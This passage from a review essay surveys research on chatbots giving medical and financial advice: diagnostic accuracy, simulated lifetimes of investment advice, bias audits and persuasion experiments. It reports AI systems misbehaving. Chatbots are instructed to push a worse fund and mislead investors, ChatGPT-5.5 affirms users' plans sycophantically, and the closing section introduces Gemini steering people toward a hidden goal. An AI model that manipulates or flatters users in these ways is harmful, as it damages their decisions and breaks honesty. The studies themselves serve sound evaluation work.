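*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it compares the chatbot's suggestions with a clinician's diagnosis. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two asked the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the symptom started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions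 but had to keep asking them for a minimum number of turns.

About 9% of participants (1,228) reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other clinician, and a panel of doctors assessed 517 of these cases in detail. The chatbot counted as correct if the diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. The versions that asked standard medical questions were correct 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain. All four of these versions did significantly better than the ordinary version. Breda and colleagues put the average advantage at 27.57%. The ordinary version was right about 47% of the time if that figure means percentage points, or about 59% if it means a relative increase.

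The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. This comparison favours the chatbot because the doctors could not examine the patients or ask their own questions.

SymptomAI shows that an interview recovers much of the information that people leave out. It is less clear that users benefit, because Breda and colleagues compared diagnoses and did not test whether the interview led people to choose better care. The accuracy figures also exclude people who never saw a clinician, perhaps because they soon felt better or couldn't afford it. And a correct diagnosis in a list of five helps only if the user picks it. Participants in the Oxford experiment were bad at choosing from an average of two suggestions.

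*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a later study by Google, offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Two led the user through set steps, and the third had minimal instructions. Clinicians found the guided conversations more comprehensive and about equally safe. People who had guided conversations were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. This is a promising use, because a doctor is there to correct mistakes. But the study surveyed people straight after the conversation, so it could not show whether their appointments went better.

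All three Google studies compared one chatbot with another, so they can show which design is better but not whether either is more useful than existing sources such as the NHS website.

### When the alternative is no care

Many people who defend medical chatbots say that critics are wrong to compare them with doctors. One in six of Gallup's recent users had trouble getting to see a provider, and for them a chatbot may not be replacing a doctor. A chatbot that is right half the time could still be better than doing nothing, especially if it identifies a stroke or an infected wound that someone would otherwise have ignored.

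The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because people without a doctor usually still have a search engine. Most of the Oxford control group used one, and the people given chatbots did no better. The argument holds only if today's chatbots lead to better choices than a search does, or if many of these users wouldn't otherwise have looked anything up. Both are plausible. A chatbot can explain things in simple words or in the user's own language, and someone who gives up on a page of medical text may keep talking to it.

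Good advice is also less useful to a person who can't act on it. A chatbot that tells an uninsured woman to see a doctor within two days doesn't help her much if she can't pay for the visit, although it could help more by also directing her to a free clinic.

Any gain for people who lack access to care has to be weighed against harm to people who have it, some of whom skip a visit because of what AI told them. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 chatbot users need to see a doctor, and that 200 of them have trouble getting care. Without a chatbot, 30% of those 200 would go, and with one 45% would, so 30 more people see a doctor. Of the other 800, 90% would go without a chatbot and 86% with one, so 32 fewer do. Averaged over all 1,000 users, the chatbot would appear to have almost no effect, because a small harm to the larger group offsets a large benefit to the smaller one.

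A convincing trial would therefore recruit people with and without access to care and ask them, before they see a chatbot, what they plan to do about their symptoms. It would then randomly assign them to a chatbot or to whatever they normally use, and follow them for some weeks to record who sought care, how soon, at what cost and with what result. After the ChatGPT Health study, John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health, similarly said that a tool like this needs a controlled trial to make sure "the benefits outweigh the harms" before a company releases it (Advisory Board, 2026).

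*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that research on whether people follow a chatbot's advice relied mostly on what they said they intended to do. Intentions are a poor substitute for data on what people actually do. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, another review, covers a study in which 53% of the patients whom an AI tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

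The studies in that second review reported no serious harm due to AI triage, with undertriage rates between 2% and 17%. This is reassuring about tools that health services run themselves, but serious harm is rare enough that small studies would probably miss it. If one in 1,000 people with new symptoms suffered serious harm from a delay, and a chatbot halved that risk, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the benefit would need

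$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.001 \times 0.999 + 0.0005 \times 0.9995}{(0.001 - 0.0005)^2} \approx 47{,}000$$

people in each group. SymptomAI, with almost 14,000 participants in five groups, was far smaller than that. A trial could get by with fewer people if it recruited only those with warning signs such as chest pain or sudden breathlessness, and measured how soon they reached a doctor. It would also have to direct anyone in obvious danger to an ambulance, whichever group they were in.

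## How good is the financial advice that chatbots give?

Chatbots give mostly sound general advice on saving and investing. Someone who followed it for decades would probably save more and invest more sensibly than most Americans do. The advice is weaker on harder questions, such as how much to spend after losing a job. It also changes with small differences in what the user writes, and chatbots still get facts about taxes and financial products wrong. The most thorough evidence comes from *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), which simulates whole lifetimes of following a chatbot's advice.

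### From a prompt to a lifetime of choices

The researchers asked 1,000 American adults from the online survey platform Prolific to write three prompts. The first described their finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers dropped 33 people who failed an authenticity check and 15 whose prompts did not address the questions, which left 952.

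Most audits of financial advice use fictional clients who supply all the relevant facts, but ordinary people leave many of them out. In one survey, respondents wrote three prompts that together averaged 97 words, and only 45% of respondents mentioned a dollar amount. The sample resembled American adults in age, gender and income, but 15% were unemployed, compared with 3% in official data, and few were over 70. In the previous three months, 48% had used AI for financial advice or information, about twice the share of all adults estimated earlier, as one might expect from an online panel.

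The simulation follows 1,000 imaginary people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each year, it matches each person with a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and puts the person's own figures into the respondent's prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answers the prompt in up to 200 words. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of savings: cash and bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency. The simulation then draws that year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random.

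In one example, a 26-year-old takes home $62,223 a year and has $17,938 in cash and bonds. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' essential expenses and investing about 15% to 25% of gross pay. GPT-5 Mini used the midpoint of each range and applied it to take-home pay. It added $5,400 to cash and bonds to bring them to about $23,300, or four and a half months' take-home pay. It put 20% of the year's take-home pay, or $12,445, into stock funds and left $44,378 for spending.

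This translation was not exact, because GPT-5 Mini used take-home pay where GPT-5.2 had referred to gross pay and essential expenses. But such errors probably matter little overall, because the main results were very similar when the researchers skipped GPT-5 Mini and had GPT-5.2 give dollar amounts directly.

### What counts as good advice

The researchers judged the advice by a life cycle model, which finds the choices that would give a household the best life it can expect on its income. The model assumes that each extra dollar of spending adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. Spending $40,000 in each of two years is therefore better than spending $60,000 in one and $20,000 in the other. In simplified form, the household chooses its spending and investments to maximise the expected value of

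$$\sum_t \beta^t \, s_t \, \frac{c_t^{\,1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $c_t$ is spending in year $t$ and $s_t$ is the chance of still being alive. The number $\beta$ measures patience, and a value below 1 means that the person cares somewhat less about later years. The number $\gamma$ measures how much the person dislikes risk.

Four pieces of practical advice follow from this. People should keep emergency savings to maintain their spending when income falls. They should own stocks, because stocks have earned more than safe assets on average, and they should own them through diversified funds, because a single company's shares add risk without a matching gain. They should also hold a smaller share of their savings in stocks as they get older, because they have fewer years of wages left to make up for a bad year in the market.

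These principles hold in most versions of the model, but the exact numbers vary. This version assumes that stocks will earn 6.4 percentage points a year more than safe assets, as they did in the United States between 1925 and 2006. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether advice goes in the right direction than for judging whether someone should hold 60% or 70% in stocks.

### Where the advice would help

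GPT-5.2 did well on the main principles. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, while nearly all the simulated people came to own them. The simulated people's equity share averaged about 65%, compared with around 30% for the respondents. It fell after age 45, whereas the respondents' share stayed flat or rose until 55. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in savings, but nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. Many of the simulated people also held small amounts of individual stocks or cryptocurrency.

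This comparison makes the advice look better than it is. The simulated people followed it every year from the age of 22 and never had a divorce or a large medical bill, while the respondents' savings reflect everything that has happened to them. A fairer test applied one year of advice to each respondent's actual finances and found much smaller gains. The share who owned stocks rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average equity share rose by about 5 points.

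GPT-5.2 also adapted its advice sensibly to what people wrote. When people mentioned inflation or a possible recession, it recommended saving about 4% more of their income and holding slightly less in stocks. When they mentioned financial hardship, it recommended saving about 10% less of their income. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* quotes Choukhmane saying the team was "somewhat surprised by how good the advice was", given the questions people had asked.

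### Where it falls short

The advice did worse when circumstances changed. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and following the advice cut their spending by a similar proportion. In the life cycle model, spending barely falls, because people live on their savings until they find work. Simulated people who were unemployed in their fifties had average savings of $1.2 million, but the advice had them spend about $25,000 a year, compared with $55,000 for people of the same age with jobs.

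Many prompts did not mention the savings, and GPT-5 Mini was instructed to set spending equal to income when the advice gave no amounts. Neither seems to be the main reason spending fell, because it fell almost as much when the researchers gave GPT-5.2 all the financial details and asked it for the amounts directly.

GPT-5.2 also relied on rules of thumb. Thirty-one percent of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%. In retirement, over 98% of withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule that retirees can safely take out 4% a year. Almost everyone in the life cycle model withdraws more than that.

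The researchers summarised this caution by finding the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best fitted the advice. The value for risk, 5.3, was ordinary, but the value for patience was 1.034. A value above 1 describes someone who cares more about the future than the present. At that rate, wellbeing at 65 counts $1.034^{30} \approx 2.7$ times as much as wellbeing at 35.

Low spending in retirement is less clearly a mistake. The life cycle model does not include the cost of a nursing home or a wish to leave money to children, and both are good reasons to hold on to savings. The researchers also suggest that a high savings target might suit people who usually fall short of their targets. The advice after job loss is harder to defend, since the savings are meant for emergencies.

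For young people, the advice was also more cautious than the life cycle model. The table shows average equity shares for simulated people with jobs.

| Age | Following GPT-5.2's advice | Life cycle model |
|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 45% | 86% |
| 30–39 | 69% | 97% |
| 40–49 | 73% | 82% |
| 50–59 | 66% | 67% |
| 60–64 | 59% | 57% |

Young people following the advice held less in stocks because they built up an emergency fund first. Few human advisers would object to this, and in some versions of the life cycle model it is also best to hold less in stocks early in life, for instance if wages tend to fall when the stock market does.

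GPT-5.2's advice rarely included rebalancing, which means buying and selling to bring a portfolio back to its intended mix. If someone has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and stocks rise by 20%, the share in stocks drifts from 60% to 64%. Restoring the original mix would mean moving $4,800 into bonds. GPT-5.2's advice mostly covered how to invest new savings and left existing holdings alone, so the simulated people's shares in stocks moved almost one for one with the market. Real investors are also slow to rebalance, but they undo about half of this drift.

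### What a better prompt fixed

The researchers then replaced people's prompts with one that a finance professor might write. It gave the person's age, job status, income and savings, stated the expected investment returns, and told GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest. The recommended saving rates and withdrawals clustered less around round numbers and the 4% rule. Spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, and retirees spent more of their savings. The patience value dropped to a more typical 0.99.

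The improvement did not come from better wording alone. The new prompt also specified that the client was single and did not care about leaving money after death, which is itself a reason to spend more in retirement. It also asked for exact dollar amounts. Even with the respondents' own prompts, asking for amounts directly had already cut the share of saving rates at multiples of 10% from 31% to 19%.

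Rebalancing did not improve even though the prompt asked whether to transfer money between accounts, so this weakness seems to come from GPT-5.2 itself rather than from careless questions.

Two other models gave similar results with the original prompts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a patience value of 1.054, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, had one of 1.032. Both recommended more savings and more stocks than people had, and had the same weaknesses as GPT-5.2 on job loss and rebalancing. The pattern is not limited to one model, though two of the three come from the same company.

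### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation assumes that people do exactly what the chatbot recommends every year for up to 68 years, so it doesn't test whether people would follow such advice at all.

GPT-5.2 also had no memory of earlier conversations. Each simulated person got a new prompt every year, often from a different respondent, so the same person could sound anxious about stocks at 30 and enthusiastic at 31. A real user who is always anxious might get cautious advice for decades, but the simulation averages out much of that effect. Unlike real users, the simulated people also could not ask follow-up questions.

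The simulation's most serious omission is probably debt. "Debt" was one of the most common words in people's prompts, but the simulated people cannot borrow, and GPT-5 Mini had to count loan repayments as spending. If GPT-5.2 told someone to pay off a credit card charging 25% interest before buying stocks, that might be the best advice in the conversation, but the simulation would record the repayment as money spent. The simulation also leaves out insurance and housing decisions.

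### Different advice for different groups

Next, the researchers ran the simulation using prompts from one group at a time, keeping pay, job losses and investment returns the same for every group.

| Prompts written by | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Equity share 2.9 points lower |
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions | People who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Equity share 1.6 points lower |
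| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Lower savings |

The groups can get different advice because they write different prompts or because the chatbot treats them differently. To separate these causes for gender, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender.

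An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the chatbot recommends the following equity shares on average.

| | Labelled as a man | Labelled as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a man | 66% | 64% |
| Prompt written by a woman | 62% | 60% |

The equity share falls by six percentage points in total, from 66% to 60%. Changing only the label lowers it by two points, and since the prompt is otherwise identical, that third of the gap must come from the chatbot. Changing only the writer lowers it by four points, so the other two-thirds comes from differences in what men and women write.

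The real effects had the same proportions but were much smaller. In a single year's advice, a prompt written by a woman lowered the share in diversified stock funds by 0.96 percentage points and a female label lowered it by 0.54, for a total of 1.50. The label accounts for roughly one-third of that total, but this fraction is approximate because the label effect has a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.83 points. The experiment measured only one year's recommendations and did not divide up the wealth gap, although Vereckey applies the same split to it.

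Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt and safe savings. If women who write this way want less risk, the chatbot is right to recommend fewer stocks. The effect of the label is harder to justify. GPT-5.2 may be using gender to guess how much risk someone wants, but it could ask instead. Choukhmane told Vereckey that some difference in advice may be appropriate because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. But women's longer lives are a better reason to increase savings than to hold fewer stocks.

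Labels for race had almost no effect, although what people wrote did make a small difference. Adding "I am Black" instead of "I am White" changed the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.03 points, and "I am Asian" lowered it by 0.16 points, which is well within chance. Companies may have trained their models to ignore explicit statements about race, so the models might still respond to subtler clues such as names or dialect.

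Some evidence suggests that chatbots respond to subtle clues about gender. Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer, in *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, left gender out of their prompts and gave the person's profession instead. ChatGPT gave less risky and more patronising advice to people in stereotypically female professions. Pay and job security also differ between professions, which could justify some of the difference in risk but not the patronising tone.

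Other audits of gender bias differ on its size and even its direction. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, changed only "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 language models and found that the models advised women to hold 1.8 points less in stock funds. The gap narrowed when the prompt contained more information about the investor. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave three models a full client profile, including risk tolerance, and found no clear gender effect for GPT 5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended slightly riskier portfolios to women. These results suggest that chatbots use gender mostly to fill in missing information, so users can reduce the bias by saying how much risk they want.

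The same audit found a small effect of ethnicity for Gemini, but not for the other two. For one client on the borderline between two portfolios, the estimated chance that Gemini would recommend the riskiest portfolio was 37% if he was White and 27% to 29% if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian.

Bias can also affect advice about saving. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) gives examples in which a language model told a man to save at least 10% of his income and a woman to save a small amount each month, even if only 100 rupees. In another pair, the advice was to keep an emergency fund covering six months of expenses for the man and three months for the woman. These are selected examples, so they do not show how large the average difference is.

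### Same client, different answers

How a person describes their attitude to risk affects a chatbot's advice much more than their gender does. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey that asked Americans in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. People chose from four answers, and 41% chose a different one the second time. The researchers gave the details of 800 of these households to seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, once with each answer and with everything else unchanged.

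When a person's answer had changed, the recommended equity share moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating the same prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some people really had become more or less cautious, especially as a financial crisis came between the two interviews. But the recommendations also changed greatly when people in Germany and Switzerland gave answers six months apart with no crisis in between.

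Financial advice should depend on how much risk a person wants to take. One answer to one question measures this poorly, but the chatbots treat it as exact. Telling the models that the answer was unreliable made some of them give steadier advice, but it also moved the advice for cautious clients towards a standard portfolio. Clients who had refused any risk were told to put 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Asking the client to confirm the answer first worked better, just as asking questions first improves chatbots' medical advice. In a scripted test where the client then corrected a mistaken answer, the swing in the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9.

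Ordinary prompts also produce less stable advice than the structured ones in this audit. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same respondent's prompts to GPT-5.2 five times, the recommended equity share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, more than twice the average gap between men and women in their simulation. Random variation partly cancels out if someone asks every year, but a gender gap doesn't, because it is always in the same direction.

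The advice also depends on the chatbot. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, GPT 5.5, Gemini and Claude each chose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks for the same 1,000 invented clients. All three chose the same portfolio for 72.9% of clients. GPT 5.5 and Gemini matched on 94.2%, so most of the disagreement involved Claude, which often chose 60% in stocks where the others chose 30%. Claude also recommended more risk to people saving for a child's education than to people saving for retirement, while the other two recommended less.

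### Errors of fact

A chatbot can recommend a sensible mix of stocks and bonds but get a tax rate wrong. In 2026, the British consumer organisation Which? tested 15 common money questions on the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and on Google's AI Overviews. Its experts' marks for accuracy averaged 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity, 61% for AI Overviews, 66% for Copilot and 67% for Gemini. These percentages are converted from marks out of 20, so 58% does not mean that 42% of ChatGPT's statements were false.

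Some of the errors could be costly. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist, and Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Several tools gave answers that applied to the United States when the question did not mention Britain. When asked about travel insurance for people with existing illnesses, ChatGPT and Gemini gave 60 to 180 days as the period of medical history that insurers check, but British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. Someone who relied on that answer could fail to declare an illness and have a claim refused.

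The tools did better on simple questions. Tips for paying off debt, which Choukhmane and colleagues could not assess, were among the three highest-scoring subjects. When asked how much someone could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools asked about salary, and three also asked about the deposit.

Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with web search turned on. The small number of questions is a weakness. In September 2025, Which? had asked six tools 40 questions about money, health, law and travel. Perplexity came top with 71%, but it tied for last in 2026 with 60%. The drop is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its rank in either test, though it doesn't show that Perplexity got worse, because the tests covered different subjects.

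Chatbots can also miss a mistake in the question. In the 2025 test, Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", but the annual limit for ISAs, which are British tax-free savings accounts, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure. Questions with false assumptions caused similar problems in the BMJ Open audit of health advice.

### Human and automated advisers

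Human advisers also give flawed advice. *Gender differences in financial advice*, which used the minutes of about 27,000 client meetings, found that advisers recommended more expensive products to women than to men. Women were also less likely to get a discount on the upfront fees for the same fund. Earlier research, reviewed in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, found that advisers often steer clients towards funds with high fees and recommend what they personally believe in, whatever the client's attitude to risk. A general-purpose chatbot earns no commission on a fund, but Choukhmane and colleagues found that 7% of GPT-5.2's answers named products from the investment company Vanguard, usually when the user hadn't mentioned it.

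In the most direct comparison, most chatbots were more cautious than professional advisers. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes how 190 advisers and nine language models each chose one of seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. Over 20 years, £100,000 would be expected to grow to about £230,700 with the advisers' average recommendation, compared with £189,100 with the most cautious model's.

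That difference of 18% almost disappears once the adviser charges a fee. The advisers' figure implies growth of about 4.27% a year. A fee of 1% a year reduces this to 3.27%, and

$$£100{,}000 \times 1.0327^{20} \approx £190{,}300$$

which is only about £1,200 more than the most cautious AI. Other AI models came closer to the advisers before fees, so their clients would be expected to end up with more money than the advisers' clients after fees. A fee may also pay for help with taxes or for someone to talk a client out of selling in a panic, and the comparison counts neither.

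More expected wealth does not necessarily mean better advice, since a riskier portfolio nearly always has a higher expected return. The researchers reply that the cautious portfolios were hardly any safer in the long run. An earlier version of the study, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, estimates that moving to the next more cautious of the seven portfolios lowers the expected return by about one percentage point a year and long-run volatility by only about 0.35 points. The conclusion depends heavily on these forecasts, and the chatbots' caution would look wiser if stocks turned out to be riskier than forecast.

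The advisers' recommendations had faults too, as advisers who held more stocks themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. Their real clients also tended to hold more stocks. The advisers worked in private banking, and over a third of their clients had more than $30 million, so the results may not apply to ordinary savers.

Robo-advisers, the other main alternative, are automated services that ask a fixed set of questions and choose a portfolio by fixed rules. They usually rebalance the portfolio automatically, which would fix one of the clearest weaknesses in GPT-5.2's advice. Earlier research also found that people who used them diversified better. Unlike chatbots, they can't discuss whether to repair a car or pay off a loan first. One earlier comparison of investment advice found that ChatGPT's recommendations for standard clients were often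 closer to academic benchmarks than those of established robo-advisers, particularly for people investing a single sum.

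## Does talking to a chatbot change people's financial decisions?

Talking to a chatbot can change what people believe about investing and which fund they choose in an experiment. Chatbots can push people towards a bad choice about as easily as towards a good one, so the effect depends on what they are instructed to recommend. No study has yet shown whether using a chatbot changes people's real savings, debts or pensions.

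### Correcting beliefs about investing

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three experiments on whether a chatbot can correct common misconceptions about investing. The researchers preregistered their main analysis plans before collecting data. The participants were Americans aged 25 to 65 with full-time jobs. Each rated ten statements from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), without knowing that all ten were misconceptions. The statements included claims that property is always a safe investment, that actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns, and that trading costs nothing if there is no commission. Participants then explained why they agreed with the statement they had rated highest, and rated it again at the end.

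In the first experiment, GPT-4o tried to talk each person out of the misconception. Its prompt included finance professors' arguments against it and the person's rating. For comparison, everyone also discussed a neutral opinion they held strongly, such as that cats are better pets than dogs. The comparison was needed because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time anyway.

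Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with the neutral opinion. Adjusting for how strongly people held each belief at the start reduced the difference to about 18 points, which is only just distinguishable from chance. On average, people ended up close to neutral rather than convinced of the opposite. The change was still there ten days later, but only 114 people, about two in five, took part in the follow-up.

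The second experiment compared the persuading chatbot with three alternatives. One group talked to a chatbot told to discuss the belief but remain neutral, one wrote out their own reasons for the belief, and one defined financial terms, an unrelated task.

| Group | Participants analysed | Change in belief compared with the unrelated task | Became more convinced by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
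| Persuading chatbot | 144 | −49 points | 8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 198 | +2 points (no clear difference) | 28% |
| Writing out own reasons | 191 | +1 point (no clear difference) | 20% |
| Unrelated task | 188 | – | 11% |

The neutral chatbot barely changed the average belief in the misconception, but it made more people surer of it. Both can be true because if an extra 17% of people each moved 14 points further towards the misconception, the average would rise by only 2.4 points.

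In Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, So says that an off-the-shelf chatbot has essentially the same effect as a text box. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the researchers told the neutral chatbot not to change anyone's mind, an instruction ordinary chatbots don't have. There is some reason to worry about ordinary chatbots, because when the researchers asked GPT-4o for its own ratings, it agreed on average with several of the misconceptions, and its answers varied when they repeated the question. But GPT-4o is an old model, and Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 steers people towards diversified funds without special instructions.

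### What the exclusions do to the results

Ross and colleagues excluded many participants, mostly for sending the chatbot fewer than three relevant messages. The first experiment kept 239 of 423 people. Its main comparison is still fair, because the same people discussed both statements, but the result applies only to people who engage with the chatbot. Someone who asks only one question may change their mind much less.

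The second experiment kept 721 of 785, but the message rule applied only to the persuading chatbot's group, where it removed 41 of 185 people. If those 41 had changed no more than the people doing the unrelated task, the effect would be

$$49 \times \frac{144}{185} \approx 38 \text{ points}$$

which is still large. However, the paper explains that only the persuading chatbot held a conversation of several turns. Some of its advantage over the neutral chatbot could therefore come from talking for longer.

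The exclusions matter much more in the third experiment, which kept 289 of 477 people. Participants placed themselves in one of seven bands of investment knowledge. The chatbot then argued against their misconception in language that matched their band or was at least three bands above or below it. The last column of the table shows what the result would be if everyone who broke the message rule had kept the same belief.

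| Chatbot's language | People before the message rule | People analysed | Average fall in belief | Average fall if excluded people had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 214 | 97 | 54 points | 25 points |
| Too advanced | 125 | 92 | 67 points | 49 points |
| Too simple | 119 | 100 | 26 points | 22 points |

Ross and colleagues conclude that matched arguments work much better than arguments that are too simple. That advantage nearly disappears under the assumption in the last column. The assumption is probably too pessimistic, but the comparison is still not reliable, because the message rule excluded more than half of the matched group and about a sixth of the "too simple" group.

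The groups also differed in self-rated knowledge. A chatbot can be three bands below someone only if that person is in the fourth band or higher, so everyone in the "too simple" group rated themselves at least average. In the first experiment, people who rated their knowledge above average changed their beliefs by about 23 points less than those who rated it below average. This difference alone could explain most of the 29-point gap between the matched and "too simple" groups.

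### Better ratings, similar donations

All of these results are ratings, which people can change without losing anything. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision with real money. Of the 572 participants, about 420 had a chance of winning £97 in a lottery and had to choose in advance how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or to decide alone.

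People rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by 0.9 standard deviations or more. But donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain the differences. The paper's full title states that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is too strong, because the data are compatible with the chatbot lowering donations by as much as £10 or raising them by about £1.

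The transcripts help explain why people could like the advice so much without acting differently. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People like being agreed with, but agreement gives them no reason to change their plans. The chatbot also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, who were strangers with no training, so its apparent effort may partly explain its high ratings.

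How much to donate, like how much to spend on a holiday or lend to a brother, depends mostly on what a person values, so there is no correct amount for an adviser to point out. A chatbot has much more room to change decisions such as which of two pension funds to choose or which debt to pay off first, because one option can be worse for almost anyone and the person may not know it.

### Choosing between two funds

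Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, created a choice that does have a right answer. In April and May 2026, participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests $x$ units each period, the final value is

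$$(x - \text{purchase fee}) \times (1 - \text{percentage fee}) \times \text{index growth}$$

Index growth is the same for both funds, so only the first two terms affect which is better. At 50 units, fund A gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and fund B gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. At 100 units, fund A gives 89.2 and fund B gives 91.2. Fund A is better up to 66 units, and fund B is better from 67 units, whatever the market does.

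Some participants chose between two funds on their own, and others first talked to a human adviser or a chatbot, GPT-5 mini. The chatbot had instructions to promote one of the funds, picked at random. Human advisers earned a bonus if the investor chose the fund they were promoting.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
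|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by a bank | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot raised that share by 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. It was clearly more persuasive than the untrained advisers. Its lead over the professionals was smaller, and less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

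A chatbot without a fund to promote would probably have helped. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time.

Bad advice misled even people who would have chosen well on their own. Among those who invested enough for fund B to be better, 88% chose it without advice, perhaps because they noticed its lower percentage fee. Only 48% chose it when the chatbot promoted fund A.

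Participants who knew about a conflict of interest followed the chatbot just as often. Those using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. They did not know which fund would earn the bonus, so a more specific warning might work better.

The stakes were very low. With average index growth, choosing the wrong fund would have cost someone who invested 100 units per period about 6 pence. People with thousands of pounds to invest have more reason to check the fees or ask a second source. The experiment shows that a chatbot can mislead people who have little reason to check its advice, but the effect could be smaller in real life.

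### Style and substance

People also judge financial advice partly by how it sounds. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 Americans short pieces of advice on everyday money problems. Each piece came in three styles: the neutral, analytical tone of an AI assistant, the structured approach of a financial planner, and the informal tone of someone on an online forum. The facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning were the same in all three.

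Participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. The differences were modest, at 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. They did not depend on labels, since the planner's style still scored higher on eight measures when participants saw no source. But participants rated the overall quality of the AI-style advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it was falsely labeled as an expert's than when it had no label.

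A different comparison may explain why this result differs from that of the donation experiment, in which people preferred the chatbot. The human advisers in that experiment were untrained strangers who wrote an average of 65 words, whereas Kapadia and colleagues compared AI-style advice with equally detailed text in a professional style.

These ratings can't show whether people recognise bad advice, because the substance of the advice never changed. The fund experiment is a better test. About two-thirds of people chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it.

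### Chatbots with a hidden goal

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could steer people when it had a goal they did not know about. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India across finance, health and public policy.

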